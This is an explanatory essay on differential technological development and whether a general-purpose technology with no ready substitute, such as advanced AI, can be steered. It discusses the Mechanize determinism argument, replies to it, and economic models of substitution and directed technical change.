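# Steering a general-purpose technology that has no ready substitute

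## What steering a technology means and why substitutes matter

Differential technological development is the strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. Clean energy is the standard example of its success. A government that wanted less coal could pay for solar panels and wind turbines, and customers still got electricity. It is much less clear whether the strategy can work for a technology that has no substitute, and people now argue about this in the case of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

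In October 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, explained why they doubt that a technology with no ready substitute can be steered. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) contrasts nuclear power with nuclear weapons. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, and they think this was easy because people could still heat their homes and run their devices on coal, oil, natural gas or hydropower, which work about as well for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, since they are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional arms, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. "Many" is open to argument, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only nine nuclear-armed states in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019)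 and gives treaties part of the credit. But the contrast is a reasonable place to start, because it is easy to hold back from using a technology when something else can do the same job.

### Differential technological development

The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), but the idea is older, as Nielsen (2024) notes. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists as forerunners. They were a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

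Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to keep everyone from developing it, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be terminal. He thought people could still influence the rate at which technologies develop and potentially their sequence. He therefore proposed to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics early, and biological weapons as late as possible.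 Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, developed early, because he thought it would help against the other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway.

In 2019 Bostrom broadened the principle. The new version refers to the development of dangerous technologies, where the earlier version referred to their implementation. He also extended it from threats to humanity's whole future to anything that could devastate civilisation, setting the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He adds that getting the order right only delays the problem if protective technologies are much harder to invent than destructive ones, or if attackers keep the advantage even once both are mature.

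A group at Oxford led by Sandbrink, with Sandberg among its members, then turned the principle into something that a research funder could use. Their working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), sorts technologies by their effect on risk:

- A risk-increasing technology does slow harm or could cause a catastrophe. A coal-fired power station is an example of the slow kind.
- A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does when engineers fit it to that power station.
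- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it was. A vaccine protects people from an engineered virus without changing anything about how someone made the virus.
- A substitute technology gives similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defence because they do not change the basic car, even though the manufacturer builds them in. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renames the principle but keeps low-emission technology as the model case. It also still requires that someone be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and that someone be able to change its timing relative to other technologies.

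The word "substitute" has now appeared in two senses. Sandbrink's group requires a substitute to carry less risk, while Barnett and colleagues require only that it do the job at a similar price, which is what "ready substitute" means from here on. Coal is a ready substitute for nuclear power, but hardly a safer one, given the soot and carbon dioxide. A ready substitute therefore makes a technology easy to abandon, but does not ensure that people will move to a safer one.

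### Why a general-purpose technology is hard to replace

Nuclear weapons have no equal, but they do only one kind of job. AI raises a further difficulty because it may turn out to be useful for nearly everything. In 1992, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that people use across most of the economy, that keeps getting better and cheaper, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computing are the usual examples. By many accounts the printing press does not qualify, because it did a fairly narrow range of things even though it changed the world.

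Each of these marks makes a single replacement less likely. Wide use does so because one substitute would have to serve many purposes. Whale oil had few important uses, and Sandberg says petroleum products made it unnecessary. He also mentions vacuum tubes, which gave way to transistors because both switch a current. Electricity would need different substitutes for different uses. A household could use gas lamps for light and a stove for heat, and a city could replace trams with diesel buses, but gas lamps could not run a telephone exchange. If, for illustration, a technology has 50 important uses, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of having a good alternative, the probability that all of them have one is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. The chances are not really independent, since one invention often serves many uses. But an invention that served all 50 would itself be a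 general-purpose technology, and people would have to ask about its risks too.

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, so a rival has to catch up with it while it advances. It also leads to further inventions, as users build machines, skills and businesses around it. A replacement that does the same task in a laboratory may not work with any of these.

Steering can still work if the danger comes from a few uses, because replacing those uses is then enough. Leaded petrol was dangerous, but refiners could remove the lead while drivers kept their cars. If the danger comes from the core of the technology, every use adds to the same risk, and partial replacement leaves most of it in place. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these descriptions fits.

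Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies because they have unpredictable effects, some good and some bad. A funder who cannot tell whether an advance makes the world safer does not know whether to speed it up, even if a substitute exists.

### Four aims of steering

Steering here means any deliberate change in a technology's course. People who want to steer may be after quite different things.

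People who steer a technology may want to stop it altogether. Bostrom would discourage work on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce, and he finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear energy would compensate for that risk. Others may want only to delay a technology, perhaps because they expect future institutions to handle dangerous inventions better. They may also want to reorder development so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which Google and the US National Security Agency, among others, are trying to put in place before quantum computers can crack today's codes. Or they may want to reshape the technology, as American engineers did in the 1960s when they began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks called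 permissive action links. Sandberg adds that the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros for years.

The lack of a substitute hinders some of these aims more than others. Stopping a useful technology permanently deprives its users of the service, so this aim most needs a substitute. Delay deprives them of it for some years. Reordering may not deprive them of anything, if someone can speed up the protective technology without slowing the other. Reshaping lets them keep most of what they wanted. Evidence that nobody can stop a technology is therefore weak evidence that nobody can reorder or reshape it.

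Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way. That rules out stopping, reordering or reshaping technologies, though they allow that delay may be possible. Determinism is the view that technologies arrive on a largely fixed path whatever people choose. Bostrom replies that even if every possible technology will be developed, the timing can still matter. His reply works against someone who thinks only that each technology is bound to come, but not against someone who thinks the order is fixed as well.

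The Mechanize position looks less stable on the order in which technologies arrive. If governments can delay one technology and leave another alone, they can change which comes first, provided that both were due at about the same time. Sandberg thinks such opportunities are common, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and some, like semaphore signalling, are known but unused for a long time until someone invests in them. Few protective technologies depend on the danger the way a telescope depends on clear glass, and a defender can often start work early. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, took the same side three weeks after the Mechanize essay appeared. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) rejects total determinism and calls differential development achievable.

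### Three meanings of "no substitute"

The claim that a technology has no substitute can also mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Having no ready substitute can mean that nobody can buy something today that does the job about as well at a similar price. For decades, solar power did not meet that standard. Research, subsidy and patience may be enough to produce a substitute that does.

Having no ready substitute can mean that none is in development. No laboratory has a candidate, and perhaps nobody knows where to look. The nuclear bomb is close to this case, since a nuclear reaction releases vastly more energy than a chemical one, and improving conventional explosives will not close the gap. Money can still pay for a search, but a substitute may not exist.

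Having no ready substitute can also mean that no single alternative covers the technology's whole range of uses, though good alternatives may exist for many individual tasks. This is the usual situation of a general-purpose technology.

People easily confuse these meanings. It is often true, and fairly easy to establish, that nothing on sale today can replace the technology, but the claim that nothing ever will is a forecast that needs its own argument. People also make the opposite mistake when they point to a good alternative for one use and conclude that society could do without the technology.

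### Putting a number on substitution

So far a substitute has been something that a technology either has or lacks. In practice it is a matter of degree, and economists measure the degree with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. It tells how strongly buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes:

quantity ratio = (price ratio)^(−ε)

Both ratios divide the alternative by the established technology, and both are scaled to start at one. If the price of the alternative halves and the other price doesn't change, the price ratio becomes 1/2. At ε = 3 the quantity ratio becomes (1/2)^(−3) = 8, so relative use of the alternative rises eightfold. At ε = 0.5 it becomes (1/2)^(−0.5), or about 1.4. Relative spending on the alternative is the price ratio times the quantity ratio, so it rises fourfold at ε = 3 and falls to about 0.7 of its old level at ε = 0.5.

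| Elasticity ε | Relative use of the alternative after its price halves | Relative spending on it | Its share of spending, if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times | 4 times | 80% |

Cutting the alternative's price reduces use of the established technology only if ε is above 1. If buyers have a fixed budget that they first split evenly between the two, the price cut makes them use 60 per cent less of the established technology at ε = 3, but about 17 per cent more at ε = 0.5. In the second case, the alternative takes up less of their budget, and they spend the savings on the established technology because the alternative cannot replace it. A government that subsidised a poor substitute to reduce use of a dangerous technology could therefore increase that use.

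The formula also applies to restraining a technology. A tax that doubles the price of the established technology also brings the price ratio to 1/2. At ε = 3, the technology's use relative to the alternative falls to an eighth of its earlier level. At ε = 0.5, it falls only to about 0.7 of that level, and most users pay the tax and keep using the technology. Barnett and colleagues give no elasticities, but their contrast implies that ε is high between nuclear power and coal and very low between a nuclear bomb and a conventional one. If ε stays below one no matter how scarce the technology becomes, no amount of the alternative can make up for losing it completely.

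ε describes switching between two things that are both for sale, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of inventing an alternative. It also varies across the uses of a general-purpose technology. Nuclear and coal-fired electricity are nearly interchangeable to someone boiling a kettle, while a navy that wants a submarine to stay under water for months has little choice but a reactor. ε can also change, as when batteries make solar power a much better substitute for gas after dark. This possibility matters for policy because growth models of clean technology lead to very different recommendations depending on whether ε is above or below one.

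There are four main views on whether a technology can be steered without a substitute. Barnett and colleagues hold that nobody can steer such a technology, only delay it for a while. Others think policy can create the missing substitute by paying for research and early sales until the alternative can compete. A third group thinks governments and firms can steer a general-purpose technology without replacing it, by changing which versions engineers build and which uses come first. Others hold that states can keep back a technology that has no substitute if enough of them fear it and they can control what its makers need.

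## The view that a technology without a substitute cannot be steered

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and pushing others, but the water still reaches the valley floor, only later. For a technology with no ready substitute, their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once the prerequisites of an invention exist, somebody makes it soon afterwards.
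2. If the invention can do something that nothing else can, it gives the people who adopt it a large and quick advantage.
3. Their rivals must then adopt it as well or fall behind.
4. Restraint can therefore delay the technology but cannot prevent it.

The lack of a substitute matters because a country that forgoes the technology has no other way to get its benefits. The conclusion also assumes, though Barnett and colleagues do not say so, that the rivals cannot agree to hold back together and check that everyone does.

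Even if all of this is right, it shows only that the technology will come, and not that the order is fixed.

### Older versions of the argument

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that bans on commercially valuable technologies would work, mainly because somebody would still develop the technology even if almost everyone obeyed the ban. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive of partial bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which leave him better off even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He also denies that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opponents of nuclear power may have made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even without an outright legal ban. A determinist can reply that reactors were never a hard case because electricity has other sources, but public hostility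 can reduce the profit a firm expects whether or not the technology has a substitute. Nielsen's point applies less to a government that wants a weapon and does not care about profit.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) suggests a much broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Neglecting a line of research would not block a capability forever, because other work would improve instruments and general understanding until even a tiny effort was enough, or people would reach the same capability by another route. The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop a technology but never did.

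The conjecture includes no dates. It is about capabilities, which several different technologies might provide, and Bostrom notes that having a capability does not mean using it. He also thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. A person can therefore accept the whole conjecture and still practise differential development.

To argue that something will happen soon rather than eventually, a determinist needs to identify a pressure that acts on people now. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks competition is that pressure. Opponents of determinism say that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe accepted the image but added that military and economic competition forces people through the door. Many groups can ignore a technology when it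 first appears, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants it. Dafoe does not conclude that people should give up trying to shape history. He wants them to have a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will last.

His mechanism starts to work only once somebody has a version of the technology that gives an advantage. Before that, nobody has lost anything to a rival, and people pursue the technology only because they expect an advantage. Differential development can work at this earlier stage, when funders are still deciding which research to pay for.

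### How soon inventions follow their prerequisites

The best evidence for the first premise is simultaneous invention, and Barnett and colleagues give good examples. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such cases were the rule and that it was one-off discoveries that needed explaining.

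These cases show that individual inventors are often replaceable. Without Bell, Gray would probably have produced a telephone at about the same time. The cases are weaker evidence that people promptly invent whatever has become possible, because patent records omit inventions that were possible but that nobody made.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that once an invention is possible, independent inventors arrive at it at random, once a decade on average, and don't stop work when they hear of one another. After ten years, about 37 per cent of such inventions will have no inventor, 37 per cent will have one, and 26 per cent will have two or more. About four in ten of the inventions people made would then be multiple discoveries, yet people would have missed over a third of the possible ones. If inventors arrive twice as often, the average wait falls from ten years to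 five, and people miss only 14 per cent in the first decade. After a century, they have missed almost nothing at either rate.

Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even if the future is nearly fixed over a century but quite open over ten years. A funder who moves researchers from one problem to another can change which invention comes first, even if both are sure to come.

Barnett and colleagues also cite GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But computing power was not the only prerequisite, and Drago thinks the others depended on choices that were not obviously profitable. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it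 secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most people there doubted that it would succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but that doesn't show how much of the change came from these choices. A determinist can say that some other company would have done the same a few years later. That may well be true, but differential development needs changes in timing of about that size.

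### What isolated societies had in common

Isolated societies are a harder test than rival inventors, who could read the same journals. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids around public squares, currency, tax officials, stone monuments and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare the eyes of vertebrates with those of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately and ended up with much the same lens, iris and retina.

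They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, and Drago disputes this example. People in Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. A lack of roads does not explain this, since the Maya built raised causeways, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain the missing carts by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also mentions a Greek machine of the second century BC for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, which nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

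The Aztecs' lack of carts is good evidence that people do not always quickly adopt what works, but it does little to show that technology can be steered, because nothing indicates that any Aztec ruler considered the cart and rejected it. A technology can fail to appear through chance, habit or lack of interest, and a government can make little use of these to steer technology.

*No True Scotland*, an essay from a series on chance in the history of technology, argues against dismissing ancient societies as no guide to an industrial world, as a determinist might. It considers five ways of deciding which societies count as properly technological and concludes that none justifies ignoring the rest. The most serious proposal is to count only what led to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner thought that technical change followed a more systematic path once capitalist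 incentives guided it. But scholars still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution depended on cheap coal, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so it is hard to say which earlier inventions led to it. What survives also distorts the comparison. Stone monuments look like a universal habit partly because stone lasts. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down.

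Barnett and colleagues can't dismiss ancient societies, since they use the Aztecs as evidence themselves. They would do better to point out that the Spaniards had ocean-going ships and the Aztecs did not, and that the Aztecs soon lost their empire. When the two societies met, they had not converged on some of the technologies that mattered most. This counts against convergence, but it supports the premise that those who fall behind suffer for it.

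Another objection to determinism is that small events can have enormous effects. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment showed five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false. A different judgement might have led to a nuclear war, which would have greatly delayed or prevented many later technologies. If history contains enough such moments, two worlds that start out alike should become increasingly different.

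Determinists can answer that the effects of most accidents cancel out, as those of losing Bell would have. This is a good answer when many people are working on the same invention, but it fails for an accident that stops technological development altogether, which is why Bostrom's conjecture applies only if development continues. Petrov's case gives little support to people who want to steer, either. They need to be able to roughly predict the effects of deliberate choices, and nobody can use a small event to bring about a chosen result if nobody can foresee which one will matter.

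### How much choice competition leaves

Past attempts at restraint give the determinists some support. Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers, and Protestantism spread anyway. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs to continental Europe and the United States. In both cases, though, the authorities tried to control something that people beyond their reach wanted and could copy. Such controls can last a long time when copying is hard. China kept silk-making from spreading to the West for centuries after trade along the Silk Road began, although the trade was lucrative. Silk gave no army a decisive advantage, so this example does not refute the premise about rivals, but it shows that "only a delay" can last several hundred years.

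*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, responds to the stream metaphor. Water does tend to run downhill, but mountain lakes also hold water, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still exist despite the pressures of the modern economy, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. However, the Amish are a weak model for a whole country. They can do without modern weapons because the US military protects them, and a state with hostile neighbours has no such protection.

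How quickly the advantage comes also matters. Ding and Dafoe (2023) write in *Engines of power* that the most profound military effects of technology arguably come from general-purpose technologies rather than from narrower ones such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. But such effects can be slow. An air force can use a bomb on the day it arrives, while electricity strengthens a country only as people build power stations, rewire factories and train electricians. A country that starts five years late may lose little, especially if it can copy what the leaders have learned. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to strengthen countries much faster, so that any nation that refuses it quickly falls far behind. They may be right, but they give no example of an earlier general-purpose technology that had this effect.

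Governments and firms also act on advantages they only expect. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to get there first. To that extent, people can bring about a race by predicting one. The race would still be hard to stop, because a government that stops believing in the advantage may have a rival that still does. But pressure that comes from beliefs can fall, for instance if a rival's programme turns out to be smaller than people feared.

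The unstated assumption that rivals cannot agree may also become less true. Humanity coordinates badly today, but better ways to verify promises, or to forecast what a technology will do, could allow agreements that nobody would sign now. A determinist can answer that such changes may take a century, while advanced AI may take a decade or two. This worry is justified, and it is why delay matters so much to people who think the technology can be steered. If governments can slow the technology even a little, their institutions have longer to improve, and better institutions may then be able to slow it further. Without any delay, those improvements will probably come too late.

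### Which technologies the claim covers

Drago objects that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but end with a claim only about technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago thinks nobody could refute the narrower claim, because whenever people leave a technology alone, a determinist can say that it must not have offered such advantages.

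Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample to this view, but they set it aside because cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage. That may be true, but readers can't tell from the essay whether they would have called cloning slow if some country had gone ahead with it.

Barnett and colleagues could answer Drago by saying in advance what counts as decisive. Researchers could set a threshold, such as doubling a country's military or economic strength within ten years. They could then rate a list of past technologies using assessments written at the time, before looking up which ones the major powers gave up. If several powers had been able to build a technology above the threshold and all had declined for generations, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim can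 be tested, but they have not tried anything like this, and a handful of examples chosen afterwards is a weak test.

Drago also finds it odd that a company would recruit people to bring about the inevitable. He compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. The criticism is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it, and hiring engineers is consistent with that view. But it does assume that engineers can change when automation happens.

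### Why full automation might win

Above all, Barnett and colleagues want to show that companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers entirely. They expect companies to settle for AI that assists workers only as long as AI has limited abilities, though many people hope this will be permanent. In their example, a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm makes a human cleaner faster, but every room still needs a person in it. A company with fully autonomous robots could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

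The example does show why a company would want to remove the person, if the robot works as well and is cheap enough, but it does not show that every country must allow this. Barnett and colleagues argue that competition will force countries to allow it, because a nation that chooses not to adopt AI will fall far behind. But a nation that uses AI to assist its workers has adopted AI, so the pressure on it to automate fully depends on how much faster a fully automated economy would grow than an assisted one.

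That difference could be small or enormous. Suppose an assisted economy and an automated one start out equal, and the assisted one grows by 10 per cent a year. If the automated one grows by 12 per cent, it will be about 20 per cent larger after ten years, and a country might accept that gap to keep people in work. If it grows by 30 per cent, it will be more than five times as large, and few governments would feel safe falling that far behind. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate the difference. Drago hopes that assistive AI can stay competitive for a long time, and he wants people to build it now, while ordinary workers still have the money to buy it.

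### What a delay can buy

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They treat this as a minor point, but the ability to delay or regulate is much of what differential development needs. Sometimes it needs only to shorten the gap between a dangerous technology and the protective one that follows it.

Suppose a dangerous technology is due ten years before the defence against it, and each year between the two brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If governments delay the technology by five years and the defence stays on schedule, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The delay almost halves the risk, even though the technology still arrives.

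The delay buys less if it holds up the defence too. Let W be the original gap in years, d the delay, and s the share of the delay that spreads to the defence. As long as the dangerous technology still comes first,

remaining gap = W − (1 − s)d

At s = 0, each year of delay shortens the time without protection by a year. At s = 1, the gap stays at ten years, and the world faces the same 18 per cent, only later. Someone who thinks technologies arrive in a fixed order is in effect saying that s is close to 1.

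It is plausible that some defensive technologies must come after the offensive ones, because engineers may need to study an attack before they can defend against it. Drago, like Sandberg, thinks this is wrong for many others. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and he sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

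A government can also change the order by permitting some uses of a technology years before others. And how a change happens can matter even when the outcome is the same. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the British Empire, where Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. In Canada and Australia the Crown gave up its power slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died.

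Delay also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner because they expect it to produce cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and a cure that comes ten years later will be too late for some people. *Water Above the Ocean* shares part of this worry, noting that slowing down could mean losing lives that self-driving cars could save. But it also warns that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. If the benefits are as large as Barnett and colleagues expect, a delay that nobody uses to prepare is a loss. Their argument that people cannot prevent the technology does not show how long a useful delay would be.

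## The view that policy can create the missing substitute

Barnett and colleagues take it as given that some technologies have no ready substitute, but governments can pay people to invent one. If a safer technology could do the same job, a country could support it until it could compete, and after that nobody would have to give anything up.

Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute because renewable power cost too much. Some people noticed that coal was warming the planet and that other sources might become cheap, so governments subsidized renewables, investors funded them and engineers worked on them years before they were profitable. Today they compete with fossil fuels on cost. Drago also puts them at close to half of all electricity production, which is about right for the European Union but too high for the world. He thinks this history counts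 against Barnett and colleagues. Their easy case was giving up nuclear power when coal was already available, and replacing coal was much harder.

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw the same lesson. In slides on their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*, they say that social mobilisation and government policy can redirect technology. Their evidence is a chart of the cost of renewable electricity since the 1980s, next to the range of fossil fuel costs in 2021. The chart shows that renewable costs fell, but it can't show how much of the fall came from policy.

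Acemoglu and Johnson want to redirect AI in the same way. They think companies now put too much effort into automation and surveillance, and too little into technology that makes workers more useful. *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their book, starts with public opinion. It argues that people should stop leaving the matter to a few entrepreneurs, and that pressure from civil society should then lead to regulation and incentives, as it did in energy. They see the government's job as making worker-friendly technology more attractive to private firms, not designing algorithms. Such technology could make people more productive in their current jobs, create new tasks, give people better information for decisions, or bring together people with different skills. In a school, for example, software could show a teacher in real time which pupils are struggling with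 what, so that the teacher could help each of them.

Drago also wants AI that helps people work, which he calls "the AI equivalent of renewable energy". He expects a harmful technology to create customers for a remedy, so workers who fear losing their jobs should be willing to pay for tools that keep them employable. He hopes for a learning curve, in which a product gets cheaper as its makers produce more of it. Because there are more individual workers than firms, he thinks makers of assistive AI could get feedback and improve faster than makers of AI that replaces people.

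The number of customers may matter less than how much they spend. Ten million workers paying $20 a month each would spend $2.4 billion a year, while ten thousand firms paying $1 million a year each would spend $10 billion. Drago concedes that more customers do not necessarily mean more purchasing power, which is partly why he wants people to invest in assistive AI before automation cuts incomes.

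### How inventors choose what to improve

Acemoglu, Aghion and two colleagues (2012) had worked out when such a push can succeed. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* models an economy that can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one. The model belongs to the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies inventors improve.

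People in the model consume a single final good, and firms make it from a clean input and a dirty one. The amount of the final good, Y, depends on the amounts of the two inputs, Y_c and Y_d:

Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

As before, ε is the elasticity of substitution. Making each input requires workers and its own kinds of machines. Making the dirty input also damages the environment, and if the damage goes far enough, the environment never recovers, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a disaster.

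At the start of each period, every scientist decides whether to work on clean machines or dirty ones. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. Later scientists start from the improved machine, so progress in each field builds on earlier progress in that field. Scientists choose the field where they expect more profit, and they compare the two with this ratio:

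Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the profit a scientist expects from research, η the chance that the research succeeds, p the price of the input, L the labour used to make it, and A the average quality of its machines at the end of the previous period. α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how large a part machines play in production. If the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

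The last three terms are three separate influences on the choice:

- The productivity effect, A_c/A_d, favours the more advanced field, because the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine.
- The price effect, (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)), favours the backward field, because its input is scarcer and sells for more.
- The market-size effect, L_c/L_d, favours the field with more workers, because they need more machines.

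How these balance depends on ε. If the inputs are substitutes, most workers are in the more advanced field, so the market-size effect adds to its lead. If the inputs are complements, meaning that firms need both together, more workers go to the backward field, and the market-size and price effects together outweigh the productivity effect. Once prices and employment have adjusted, and leaving out a correction for research in the current period, the ratio becomes

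Π_c/Π_d ≈ (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at 1/3, so at ε = 3 the exponent is 4/3, and clean research is 0.5^(4/3), or about 40 per cent, as profitable as dirty research. All the scientists therefore work on dirty machines, which widens the gap and makes clean research even less profitable in the next period. Economists call this path dependence, the tendency of an early lead to attract further investment and so to persist. Without policy, the economy in the model always ends in disaster.

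A government can prevent this by subsidising the profits from clean research. In this example, the subsidy would have to make those profits about two and a half times as large. The necessary subsidy shrinks as clean machines improve, and the government can end it at about the time they catch up with dirty ones, because scientists will then choose clean research without it.

### When temporary help is enough

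Whether a temporary subsidy also prevents the disaster depends on how good a substitute the clean input is. Acemoglu and colleagues call the inputs strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1−α) (1.5 when α is 1/3), weak substitutes if ε lies between 1 and that threshold, and complements if ε is below 1. The table works out an example of each, with clean machines half as good as dirty ones at the start. In the examples for the two kinds of substitutes, policy has moved all research to clean machines, which then improve by 2 per cent a year.

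| Case | Example | What clean research pays at first, relative to dirty | Dirty production in the long run | Policy that prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | ε = 3 | 0.40 | Falls by about 2% a year | Temporary research subsidy |
| Weak substitutes | ε = 1.2 | 0.91 | Grows by about 0.4% a year | Lasting policy, such as a permanent carbon tax |
| Complements | ε = 0.5 | 1.26 | Grows along with the economy | An end to long-run growth |

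With strong substitutes, workers move to the clean sector as its machines improve, and dirty production shrinks. The temporary subsidy is enough as long as the environment started in good enough condition.

When substitutes are weak, dirty production keeps growing even though nobody is improving dirty machines. As clean goods become plentiful, the dirty input becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises enough to make producing more of it worthwhile. Cheaper final goods also make it cheaper to build machines for the dirty sector. The research subsidy can still end then, but the government must keep restraining dirty production.

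If clean and dirty inputs are complements, clean research doesn't need policy support, because it is already more profitable while clean machines lag behind dirty ones. Scientists work on clean machines until they catch up, then divide their time between the two. But the economy can't grow in the long run without more of the dirty input, so only an end to growth can prevent an environmental disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "Greenpeace" answer.

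A "temporary" policy can last a very long time. Acemoglu and colleagues made a rough calculation for fossil and non-fossil fuels using two values of the elasticity of substitution, ε = 10 and ε = 3, both of which describe strong substitutes. At 10, the clean sector supplies 90 per cent of inputs within 30 years. At 3, this takes more than a century, even if the government gives great weight to future generations and immediately moves all research to clean technology. If the government gives them less weight, the best policy doesn't move research until about year 50, the carbon tax rises for over 185 years, and the temperature rises for about 300 years until it is close to the disaster level of six degrees.

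They also found that a government should use both a carbon tax and a research subsidy. The tax cuts pollution now, while the subsidy makes later cuts cheaper. A government that used only the tax would have to set it much higher to influence research as well. In one of their calculations, the tax would have to start 40 times as high.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a dangerous technology can give people more time to prepare for it, but delaying support for a substitute leaves them less time, because the dangerous technology keeps improving in the meantime.

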